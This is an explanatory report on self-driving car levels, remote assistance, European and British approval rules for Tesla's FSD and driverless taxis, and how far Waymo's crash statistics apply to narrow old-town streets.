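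Waymo did disclose how its remote assistance works. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and they advise the cars but don't steer them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Agents respond when a car requests help, rather than passively monitoring its video, and the car can reject their advice. Waymo says its system resolves most requests before anyone responds, according to Particle.news' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

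The number of agents gives a rough idea of how much help is possible. If 3,000 cars are on the road and each of the 70 agents helps one at a time, at most 2.3 percent of the cars can be getting help at any moment. That is too few for the agents to be driving or constantly supervising the whole fleet, but they could still help often. If each request takes 20 seconds, they can answer 12,600 an hour, or one per car every 14 minutes.

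A car can ask for remote assistance every day and still be Level 4, as long as it never depends on a remote person for the fallback. Depending on one would make it Level 3.

A practical test of whether a vehicle is at Level 4 is what it does when it asks remote staff for help and nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its trucks would then do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Several of the other companies gave similar answers about their cars. If these answers are true, the vehicles are at Level 4, regardless of how many people work in the control rooms.

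The National Transportation Safety Board, the US transport accident investigator, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Markey's office cites the case to dispute the companies' assurance that their systems would ignore dangerous advice.

The case also shows that J3016 is unclear about whether a person may recognise objects for a Level 4 system. Recognising objects is part of the driving task, which such a system is supposed to perform completely. Yet in SAE's example of the empty bag, a remote person does the recognising. The agent in the school bus case did much the same and made a mistake. Under SAE's definitions the car was still at Level 4, because it did the driving and could have stayed where it was. The objection is fair as a point about safety, since a person's mistake led to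 a dangerous manoeuvre in a car that supposedly needs no human.

Agents also need local knowledge. Half of Waymo's agents hold a foreign driving licence rather than an American one. An agent advising a car at the alley in the old-town lane would have to know that German law gives priority to traffic from the right there.

Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Barbara Wendling's rule of thumb is that steering a car by joystick makes it Level 3, which would rule out Level 4 for these cars, but the SAE standard is more lenient. In one of its examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down and parks itself at the side of the road, and a remote driver then drives it back. The vehicle stays at Level 4 because it reached the safe stop by itself.

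Tesla's taxis are therefore at Level 4 if staff only move cars that have already stopped safely, and at Level 3 if the cars need staff to get them to safety. Tesla hasn't published enough to tell which, and it gave no figures for the delay on the connection. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 16 km/h, a car travels 1.3 metres in that time, and in the old-town lane it has 35 centimetres to spare on each side.

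Waymo has a tool for remotely moving stopped cars at up to 2 mph (about 3 km/h), which only a team in the United States may use. The company told Congress that it had never used remote driving on public American roads, according to *Google's Waymo Tells Congress It Has Never Used Remote Driving*.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened much of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers go in order of arrival. They handled more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but some cars first sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the agents fell behind. Cars waited in the streets, some of them in junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

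At the rates above, 70 agents can answer 210 requests a minute. If 600 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits almost three minutes, and it may reach another dark junction a block later. A small staff can handle ordinary requests because they come at scattered times, but a power cut makes every car need the same help at once.

Waymo's cars behaved as Level 4 requires that day, standing still when help came late instead of driving on blindly. But the day also gives Markey's objection its best support, because a service that stalls when its helpers are busy depends on them. Both points hold because the J3016 levels depend on whether a car can keep itself safe, not on whether it can keep moving, which matters to the people stuck behind it. American lawmakers have started to address the problem of stopped cars blocking the road. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho,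 2026) describes proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

### London: one car, two descriptions

Uber and Wayve eventually want to run their London cars without a licensed driver. SAE classifies prototypes by the level they are intended to reach, so these cars already count as Level 4, even though the law treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver.

The level refers to the product that Wayve is developing, whereas the law has to establish who is responsible if the car hits a cyclist today. SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal and warns that "driver" may mean something else in law.

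A Tesla in Rotterdam is at Level 2 and a Wayve-equipped Uber in London is at Level 4, even though both drivers watch the road and stay ready to grab the wheel. If Wayve removes the driver, the car's legal position will change completely, but it will still be at Level 4. Wayve's software could also run at both levels, since Nissan plans to use it for supervised driver assistance in its own cars.

### Level 5: promises and mapped cities

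Elon Musk made the best-known promise of Level 5 in July 2020, when he told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla would complete the basic functionality for it that year. A few months later, Tesla told California's vehicle authority that its city driving feature was at Level 2. Musk's more recent target of two million Cybercabs in the United States would not require Level 5. Kothari advises scepticism because Tesla has a record of missing such targets.

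Some companies never promised Level 5. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, said in 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints. Waymo has since built the largest driverless service in the United States without claiming Level 5, which suggests that a company can succeed without reaching that level.

A service limited to certain cities can't qualify as Level 5, even with a perfect safety record. If Waymo's cars drove a billion kilometres in a hundred cities without a crash but couldn't take passengers outside those cities, they would still be at Level 4.

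A Level 5 car can rely on a map, but the map has to cover practically everything. One of SAE's examples of Level 5 is a car that can drive on all mapped roads in the United States that a human could navigate. Germany has about 52,000 square kilometres of built-up and transport land. The KITScenes project needed about 170 hours to map each square kilometre. At that rate, mapping all of this land would take nearly 9 million hours, or the work of about 5,500 people for a year. A large car company could pay for that once, but keeping the map correct through every set of roadworks would be harder.

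Optimists expect driving models to make most of this work unnecessary. Without a conventional high-definition map, Wayve's cars can already drive anywhere in London except the airports, which no company could have offered ten years ago. Even Shaw, who doubts many of Tesla's claims, accepts that data from one city improves a general model everywhere and should speed up the next launch. If the excluded areas keep shrinking, Level 4 could become Level 5 without another breakthrough. Under the standard, Level 5 also requires only the ability of a typically skilled driver, who sometimes gets lost or scrapes a mirror and doesn't drive in a blizzard.

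Sceptics reply that companies expand into the easy places first, so the speed of expansion so far is weak evidence of how quickly they will reach the rest. The Star reports that Waymo's cars still encounter situations they are not prepared for, despite having more driving experience than any other American fleet. Shaw adds that private owners are much harder to serve than a managed fleet, and would not trust an "almost L4" car without local maps and radar or lidar in bad weather.

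The areas will probably keep growing, as the optimists expect, but that doesn't bring a Level 5 claim much closer. A taxi company earns most of its money on busy streets, and each lane it adds later costs more to test and brings in fewer fares. It can stop expanding at any point and still have a good Level 4 business. A manufacturer that declared Level 5 would have to include the old-town lane and thousands like it, most of which would never earn back the cost of the work.

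## What must a company show before European law lets the driver leave?

A manufacturer can declare a car Level 4, but in Europe it needs two kinds of permission before the car may drive itself on any road. The first is type approval, a vehicle authority's certificate that a model, or a system in it, meets the technical rules. The second comes from national law, which determines who may operate the car, on which streets, and whether somebody has to sit at the wheel.

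In Europe, manufacturers need type approval before the first sale. In the United States, according to RDW, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the authority checks them once they are in use. European lawmakers use their own categories instead of the SAE levels. The EU regulates "fully automated vehicles", the United Nations has separate regulations for different kinds of system, and British law classifies vehicles by whether they are "self-driving".

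### Approving a car with an empty driver's seat

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for driverless vehicles. It covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does; driving a predefined route between fixed points; and parking in predefined car parks. A Level 5 car that its owner could take anywhere would fit none of these.

The manufacturer first declares the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself, and then presents a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions. For the old-town lane, the manufacturer would have to identify hazards such as a child behind a parked car or a van coming round the bend, explain how the car deals with each, and estimate the remaining risk. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's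 safety management, examines the safety case and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. Simulations count as evidence if the manufacturer shows that they match real driving. After approval, the manufacturer must keep reporting safety problems.

In a footnote, the regulation suggests an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. No test programme could confirm this in advance. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was no higher would take about 30 million hours without a death, or almost three and a half years with 1,000 cars driving day and night. The authority therefore has to rely mainly on the company's analysis, and the authority's own tests can only catch errors that happen fairly often.

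The EU also limits this approval to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The European Commission announced in March 2025 that it would remove this limit, starting with automated parking. *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026) still gave the cap as 1,500 in September 2026 and contrasted it with Pony.ai and Verne's plans for more than 2,000 robotaxis. But the cap applies per year, so a taxi company could complete a fleet of that size in the second year. The cap is a much bigger obstacle for a manufacturer that wants to sell driverless cars to the public, since a model that sells 200,000 a year would reach it in three days.

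Croatia cleared the driverless rides in Zagreb under national rules, so they don't depend on this approval. Popa points out that such permission is valid only in the country that grants it. The companies would have to apply again to carry passengers in Slovenia.

### Germany approves the streets as well

Each EU country can decide where driverless vehicles may operate, even when a vehicle has EU-wide approval. Germany has had a law for this since 2021. The federal vehicle authority first approves the vehicle. A state authority then approves the operating area, which is the set of public roads where the vehicle may drive without a driver. Only then can the owner register the vehicle for driverless use.

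A street can fall within a taxi's ODD but outside its approved operating area. A company might design its taxi for all streets with at least 2.7 metres of clear width, which would include the gap beside the parked cars in the old-town lane. The taxi still couldn't drive itself there until the state authority approved the lane. The authority has to consider whether the vehicle suits the particular roads, so it could refuse a lane where a stopped car would block an ambulance's only way in.

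German law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres. If a delivery van blocks the lane, for example, and the taxi could get past only by breaking a traffic rule, the taxi has to stop and propose a manoeuvre. If the supervisor approves it, the taxi carries it out itself, an arrangement SAE calls remote assistance.

Some companies find the area approvals burdensome. In its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen ("Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren")* (2025), CARIAD asks for rules that apply across all the federal states and approvals that are proportionate and economically workable. A company that operates in several states has good reason to want one procedure, but somebody still has to examine the individual streets, and a uniform procedure could include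 that.

### Level 3 has to stay on the motorway

UN Regulation 157 covers the Level 3 systems that Mercedes and BMW have sold in Germany. It originally limited them to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. Drivers may switch on these systems only where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic.

The old-town lane fails both conditions, as does almost every other street in a town centre. Even if a manufacturer built a Level 3 system that drove through the lane perfectly, it couldn't get the system approved under this regulation.

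The UN has been preparing a broader regulation on automated driving systems, not limited to motorways. Its working party on automated vehicles completed a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the responsible world forum for a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit, tests, and in-service monitoring, and the system is judged against a competent and careful human driver. A UN regulation normally takes effect about half a year after adoption, so no manufacturer could get approval under this one before 2027. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport authority, expects that self-driving vehicles could appear on Finnish roads as early as 2028.

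### Britain has two routes

Under Britain's own test, set by the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle is self-driving if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is controlling it or watching the road to intervene immediately. A system that needs a supervising driver fails this test, however well it drives. The Act also requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

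The full authorisation system is due in 2027. The government opened a permit scheme for passenger services early, on 15 May 2026. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs it, and Popa explains that the scheme allows trials with or without a safety driver. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

Uber and Wayve used the older route, private hire licensing, which always requires a human driver. Popa therefore calls the reason for the driver legal rather than technical. That doesn't explain why the companies chose this licence when the permit scheme had already been open for 16 weeks. They probably had little to gain from a permit, because they wanted a driver on board for now anyway and Transport for London already knew how to license cars with drivers.

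No operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process by 4 September. Waymo, which wants to remove the driver, still had no permit in late November.

### Tesla asks for an exemption

Tesla has instead kept the driver. UN Regulation 171 sets the usual rules for driver assistance. According to Traficom, an approved system may currently steer, but the driver has to keep hold of the wheel, except with some systems on motorways. Tesla wanted drivers to be able to let go of the wheel in towns too.

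Article 39 of the EU's type approval law, Regulation 2018/858, lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The approval is provisional and valid in one country until the EU decides, though other countries may recognise it in the meantime. Ford has used Article 39 for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

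Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published evidence, lists five requests:

- to start manoeuvres such as lane changes on motorways without the driver's hands on the wheel;
- to do the same on all other roads;
- to start them even if the system has just warned the driver for not paying attention;
- to corner harder than the regulation allows;
- to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases, to keep up with traffic.

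In a narrow street, the exemption for inattentive drivers would worry pedestrians most, because the car could start to pull out around a parked van while it was still prompting its driver to look up.

Tesla argues that regulations written for software that follows fixed, predictable rules don't fit a neural network that has learned from human driving. That is a fair description of an end-to-end driving model. Such a model is also harder for the authority to assess, because its software has no written rules for an inspector to check.

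### The Dutch regulator's reasons

RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW. The testing took over 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in extreme weather and in complex city traffic. RDW also checked how Tesla had collected its data and had its own experts review the statistics. Tesla now has to report every month instead of every year.

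Nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had by then driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is only 600 km per car, and RDW didn't define "relevant".

RDW mainly argues that the car and driver are safe together because the car monitors the driver so strictly. In April, RDW said this made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June, RDW was making the weaker claim that the system was "at least as safe", which would still be enough for Article 39.

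*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back the review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The emails, which Reuters obtained, show what Tesla wanted, but they are weaker evidence that RDW gave in, given how much testing it did. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it did give in, because RDW keeps some of the information confidential to protect Tesla's business.

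### What the critics say

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, wrote to the European Commission on 30 April. *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (ETSC, 2026) disputes that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those already prevented by automatic braking and lane departure prevention, which new cars in the EU must have anyway. ETSC also asked RDW how the car detects that a driver's hands are free, and what happens if the driver is holding a phone.

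Traficom takes a more favorable view of the system and says it often makes safer decisions than a human. In June, however, the agency was still unsure whether drivers could take over in time. A driver whose hands are off the wheel first has to reach for it, possibly while it is turning, and keep watching the traffic. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may make sudden mistakes.

The old-town lane leaves very little time for this. If a car doing 20 km/h veers 5 degrees towards the wall, it uses up its 35 centimetres of clearance in about 0.7 seconds. A driver already holding the wheel might just manage to correct that, but one whose hands are in their lap almost certainly would not, even if the car had been monitoring their eyes closely.

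### Fifty percent over the limit

Most of the political argument was about speed. The system had a "speed offset" that drivers could set to up to 50 percent above the limit. Traficom explains that this was a maximum and not a target, since the car still adapted its speed to the situation. Tesla justified the offset partly by the risk that the car would misread a limit and drive too slowly.

Sweden's transport administration recommended in April that EU countries reject the system unless Tesla removed this ability. It warned that systematic speeding "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits" (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). In September, ETSC (2026) argued that the function breached UN and EU rules. Denmark and Estonia approved the system anyway, on the grounds that drivers remain responsible, including for their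 speed.

As a compromise, Germany's transport ministry said on 6 October that it would support EU approval with a 10 percent speed margin and a new name, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The ministry accepted that driving slightly too fast can sometimes help traffic flow. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla then requested the change and RDW approved it on 3 November. The margin resets to zero whenever the driver starts the car, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

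In a 30 km/h zone, the old margin allowed 45 km/h and the new one allows 33 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 17 metres to stop from 45 km/h, 11 from 33 km/h and 9 from 30 km/h. The change therefore removed most of the added danger. Sweden's objection in principle still applies, because the driver can still have the car exceed a speed limit it has detected.

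### The vote on 15 December

Jakobi counted twelve EU countries that had recognised the Dutch approval by 2 December, including Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Croatia, Latvia and, most recently, Italy. Germany supports EU approval but hasn't recognised the Dutch approval.

A committee of the member states could now decide for the whole EU. It did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission moved the next one from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany and France have about a third of the population, so they could have blocked approval with a few allies. This helps explain why Tesla changed the speed margin for them after leaving it in place when Sweden objected.

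France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Jakobi reports that the Commission is drafting a decision, but that everyone involved thinks further technical changes are necessary. If the countries reject the system, the national approvals lapse after six months.

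Once the EU authorises an exemption under Article 39, Article 40 requires the Commission to start adapting the general rules. Traficom expects this to take around two years, after which any manufacturer could use the same technology. ETSC therefore objects that a committee meeting in private would in effect decide whether Europe wants hands-off driving in towns. It wants a public discussion before the vote. That seems reasonable, since people who walk and cycle in these streets have had no formal part in the procedure.

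UN negotiators are also discussing wider rules for driver assistance. ETSC's *Briefing* describes proposals that would let cars on motorways start manoeuvres by themselves while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Tesla's exemption already goes further, because it also covers towns.

### Has anyone tested a street like the old-town lane?

None of these rules prescribes a test on an unmarked street too narrow for two cars. Under the EU's driverless regulation, the tests depend on the ODD the company declares, so it has to show that its car can handle such streets only if it includes them. Several of the standard tests are also written for roads with lanes. For example, the car has to keep a stable position in its lane and react when another vehicle cuts in.

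The Tesla case has produced the most detailed public evidence. Traficom says the system doesn't need to identify lane markings to operate, which is a necessary first step. Tesla also tested it on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen between June and November 2025, with a trained driver ready to take over. The company says it had not trained the system on these routes, which matters because driving models tend to do better on streets they were trained on.

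Tesla counted every encounter with a crossing, junction or similar feature as a separate test, more than 230,000 in all. A test failed if the driver had to intervene. The table shows some of the results.

| Situation | Tests | Failed | Average tests per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living street (pedestrians have priority) | 199 | 3 | 66 |
| Road narrowing | 2,282 | 20 | 114 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 47,474 | 161 | 295 |
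| Giving way at a cycle lane | 7,108 | 10 | 711 |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 14 |

Tesla classified none of the failures as safety-critical. This is a respectable result for driver assistance, since the driver is there to step in. But someone who lives on a living street and drives in and out once a day would have to intervene about once a month.

The 199 tests also involve very few streets. Tesla drove each route at least 32 times, so if every run passed the same living streets, there were at most six. There is no category for streets without lane markings. The list of situations does include narrow dike roads, where the car has to negotiate with oncoming traffic much as it would in the old-town lane, but the published summary gives no results for them.

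Tesla's engineers also drove the system about 1.6 million km around Europe, but only about 6 percent of that was on local access roads, which would include most small residential streets.

A German state authority could use a better test before adding the old-town lane to an operating area. It could ask the company to drive through the lane 300 times with a safety operator, at different times of day and with different cars parked along the side. At 200 metres per trip and 10 km/h, this would take only six hours of driving. If the operator never had to help, the authority could be 95 percent confident that the car gets stuck on no more than about one trip in a hundred.

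## How much does the safety record elsewhere say about these streets?

No operator has published a crash rate for driverless cars on narrow or shared streets in Europe. The best evidence on driverless safety comes from Waymo's taxis in five American cities, where most streets are wider and pedestrians usually keep to the pavement.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody in the driver's seat. They drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

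The cars were in about 180 crashes that injured somebody, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected from human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
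|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Seven pedestrian crashes and nine cyclist crashes are small numbers, so luck could have played a part. With worse luck, the same cars might have had as many as 14 and 17. Even then, the reductions would be about 84 percent for pedestrian crashes and 74 percent for cyclist crashes, if the human figures are right.

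### Where the human figures come from

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in each county, leaving out motorways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It raises the injury figure to account for unreported crashes, using a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense parts of a city.

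Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles both for its own cars and for human drivers. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes for humans and vehicles for Waymo would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The choice of districts makes a much bigger difference, as an independent study shows. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. They used the human crash rate for the whole built-up area around each city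 and didn't adjust it for unreported crashes. Instead, they read the crash reports that companies have to file about their Level 4 vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 percent of the 736 crashes.

Overall, the study found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's, but the study's results for individual cities differ from Waymo's.

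| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | The same, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's injury crashes compared with humans, Waymo | Waymo's police-reportable crashes compared with humans, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | −84% | +3% |

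The two crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Unreported crashes explain a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, because one rate covers the dense districts where the taxis work and the other includes the suburbs. Waymo's choice of the dense-district rate seems fairer, since a taxi in the city centre should be compared with other cars there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also explain the weak San Francisco result.

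The result for Austin means very little, because it rests on two crashes.

The independent study counted only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, too few to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers for either group. The rate for cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69 times. The strong results for pedestrians and cyclists therefore come from Waymo's own analysis of its longer record, though Waymo publishes the data for others to check.

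Critics also point out that many of the taxis are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes had nobody on board. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at driverless cars from all American operators and estimated that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap in how often a crash injures someone. This is a fair criticism of the overall injury figures, but it hardly affects those for pedestrians and cyclists, who are just as exposed whether or not the taxi has a passenger.

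Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept this and say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a service safe. A related objection is that the taxis are newer than most cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance data that partly answers this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

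### The figures Tesla gave European regulators

Tesla's evidence is weaker, and it concerns a system that a driver has to supervise. In November 2024, while seeking Dutch approval, Tesla sent RDW a link to its safety statistics and wrote that more use of the system "leads to safer roads". In a presentation it sent to Swedish regulators in April 2026, Tesla claimed that its cars travel more than seven times as far between crashes when using the system as the average American driver does, and that the system could have saved 32,000 lives. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) revealed this correspondence in June.

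Reuters had already asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review Tesla's method. Ten of them said the figures amounted to misleading marketing, according to Carrier Management (2026).

The main problem is that Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off and compared them with an American rate that includes much milder ones. Waymo's figures for human drivers give a rough idea of the effect. In its cities, an airbag goes off in a human driver's own car about 1.06 times per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Comparing these rates as Tesla did would make average human drivers look about four times as safe as they are.

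Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks many safety features. The estimate of lives saved assumes that Teslas replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles.

The mix of roads can also distort such a comparison, because drivers choose where to switch the system on. Suppose the system and human drivers both have one crash per million km on motorways and four in towns. If the system does 80 percent of its distance on motorways and human drivers do 30 percent, the system will have 1.6 crashes per million km overall and the drivers 3.1. The system would look almost twice as safe, even though it is no safer on either kind of road.

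The supervising driver prevents some of the crashes that the system would otherwise cause. The statistics cover the driver and the system together, so they can't show what would happen in the old-town lane with nobody watching. Senator Markey's office (2026) warned that Tesla's claims may also affect how people use the system.

RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". It denied that Tesla had misled it, NL Times reports in *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). Gore-Langton's *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament the disputed figures had played no part in the approval.

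RDW says it compared test cars using the system in Europe with recent Teslas that didn't have it. This is a much better comparison, because the cars are of similar age and meet the same safety rules. But the test cars drove only 1.8 million km. Teoh and colleagues' rate for American human drivers implies fewer than two injury crashes over that distance, so injuries alone could hardly have shown a difference. RDW may have used more frequent events, such as hard braking, but it hasn't published what it measured.

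Norway's road authority, which has seen the Dutch data, told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than the Dutch data do, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. This supports both the critics of Tesla's figures and RDW's statement that it used different figures.

The researchers' criticism doesn't apply directly to the European version of the system, which differs from the American one (ETSC, *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*, 2026).

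On 1 December, NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026) reported that RDW had still recorded no relevant incident requiring it to intervene. This is mildly reassuring, but a regulator may have no reason to intervene if a car scrapes a wall or a cyclist breaks a wrist. An ETSC spokesman told Reuters that Tesla should let a university verify its data, which would be more informative than another statement from either side.

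### Does a good record carry over to other streets?

Engineers call it a change of domain when a system has to work in conditions that differ from those in its training or testing. Its performance may drop, as it did when software trained elsewhere had to predict how people would move in Delft. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledged that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to compare automated and human driving across different operational design domains.

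Waymo's results in different cities give some reason for optimism. Human drivers' injury-crash rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71 per million miles across the five cities, but Waymo's stays between 0.52 and 0.86. Its cars seem to cope about equally well in spread-out Phoenix and hilly, crowded San Francisco.

However, almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the taxi is usually the vehicle in front. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind and only 2 the other way round. The steady rate therefore partly measures how often other people drive into a taxi, which is a poor guide to how the taxi would behave in a lane full of pedestrians.

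One company's safety record doesn't carry over to another, even in the same city. In San Francisco, Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles over its first million or so driverless miles, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Cruise, another Level 4 service, had about 60 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues warn that their own results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo doesn't yet operate.

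Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues give crash rates by street width or lane markings. The closest figures are for speed limits. Of Waymo's police-reportable crashes, 48 percent happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8 percent for human drivers. Waymo's taxis may spend more time on slow streets, so this difference doesn't show that they are worse there. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates because they didn't have mileage for each speed limit. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026).

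The types of crash are more informative. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided, 389 (46 percent) were between vehicles at junctions and 143 (17 percent) involved pedestrians or cyclists. Junction crashes between vehicles must be rare in the old-town lane, where a car coming out of the alley is barely moving. So most of the headline figure of 82 percent comes from dangers that hardly exist in the lane.

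A collision between two cars meeting in a narrow passage would count as head-on, one of the few crash types for which Waymo shows no clear improvement over human drivers. Its cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that could be chance. These were probably fast crashes on wider roads, many of them caused by the other driver, so they may have little to do with narrow streets. Still, the record contains no evidence that Waymo is better than people at handling oncoming cars in a narrow passage.

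A self-driving car also tends to be stationary when it is hit. Jang found that in crashes where two vehicles going the same way scraped each other, the driverless car was stationary 65 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. Stopping is usually the safe choice on a wide street, but in the old-town lane it blocks the way.

The reduction in pedestrian crashes is probably the most likely to carry over. Self-driving cars avoid crashes caused by drunk, speeding or distracted drivers, and that advantage is the same in a Dutch *woonerf* as in Phoenix. But a taxi may meet more people within arm's reach in 200 metres of old town than in several kilometres of Phoenix. Even if it handled each encounter just as well, it would then have more crashes per kilometre.

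### How far would a car have to drive there?

The alternative is to collect a record on the streets themselves. Suppose crashes happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per kilometre. The probability of having none in *n* kilometres is

*e*^(−*rn*)

If *r* is 3/*n*, this probability is *e*^(−3), or about 5 percent, and it is lower at any higher rate. Driving *n* kilometres without a crash therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

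Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument well known in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Waymo's driverless record is still slightly shorter than that.

A fleet's record covers much less distance on one kind of street than it does overall. Suppose a fleet in a European city drives one million km, 2 percent of it on unmarked shared streets. That is 20,000 km, or 100,000 trips through a lane 200 metres long. If the cars injure nobody there, we can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below one injury crash per 6,700 km.

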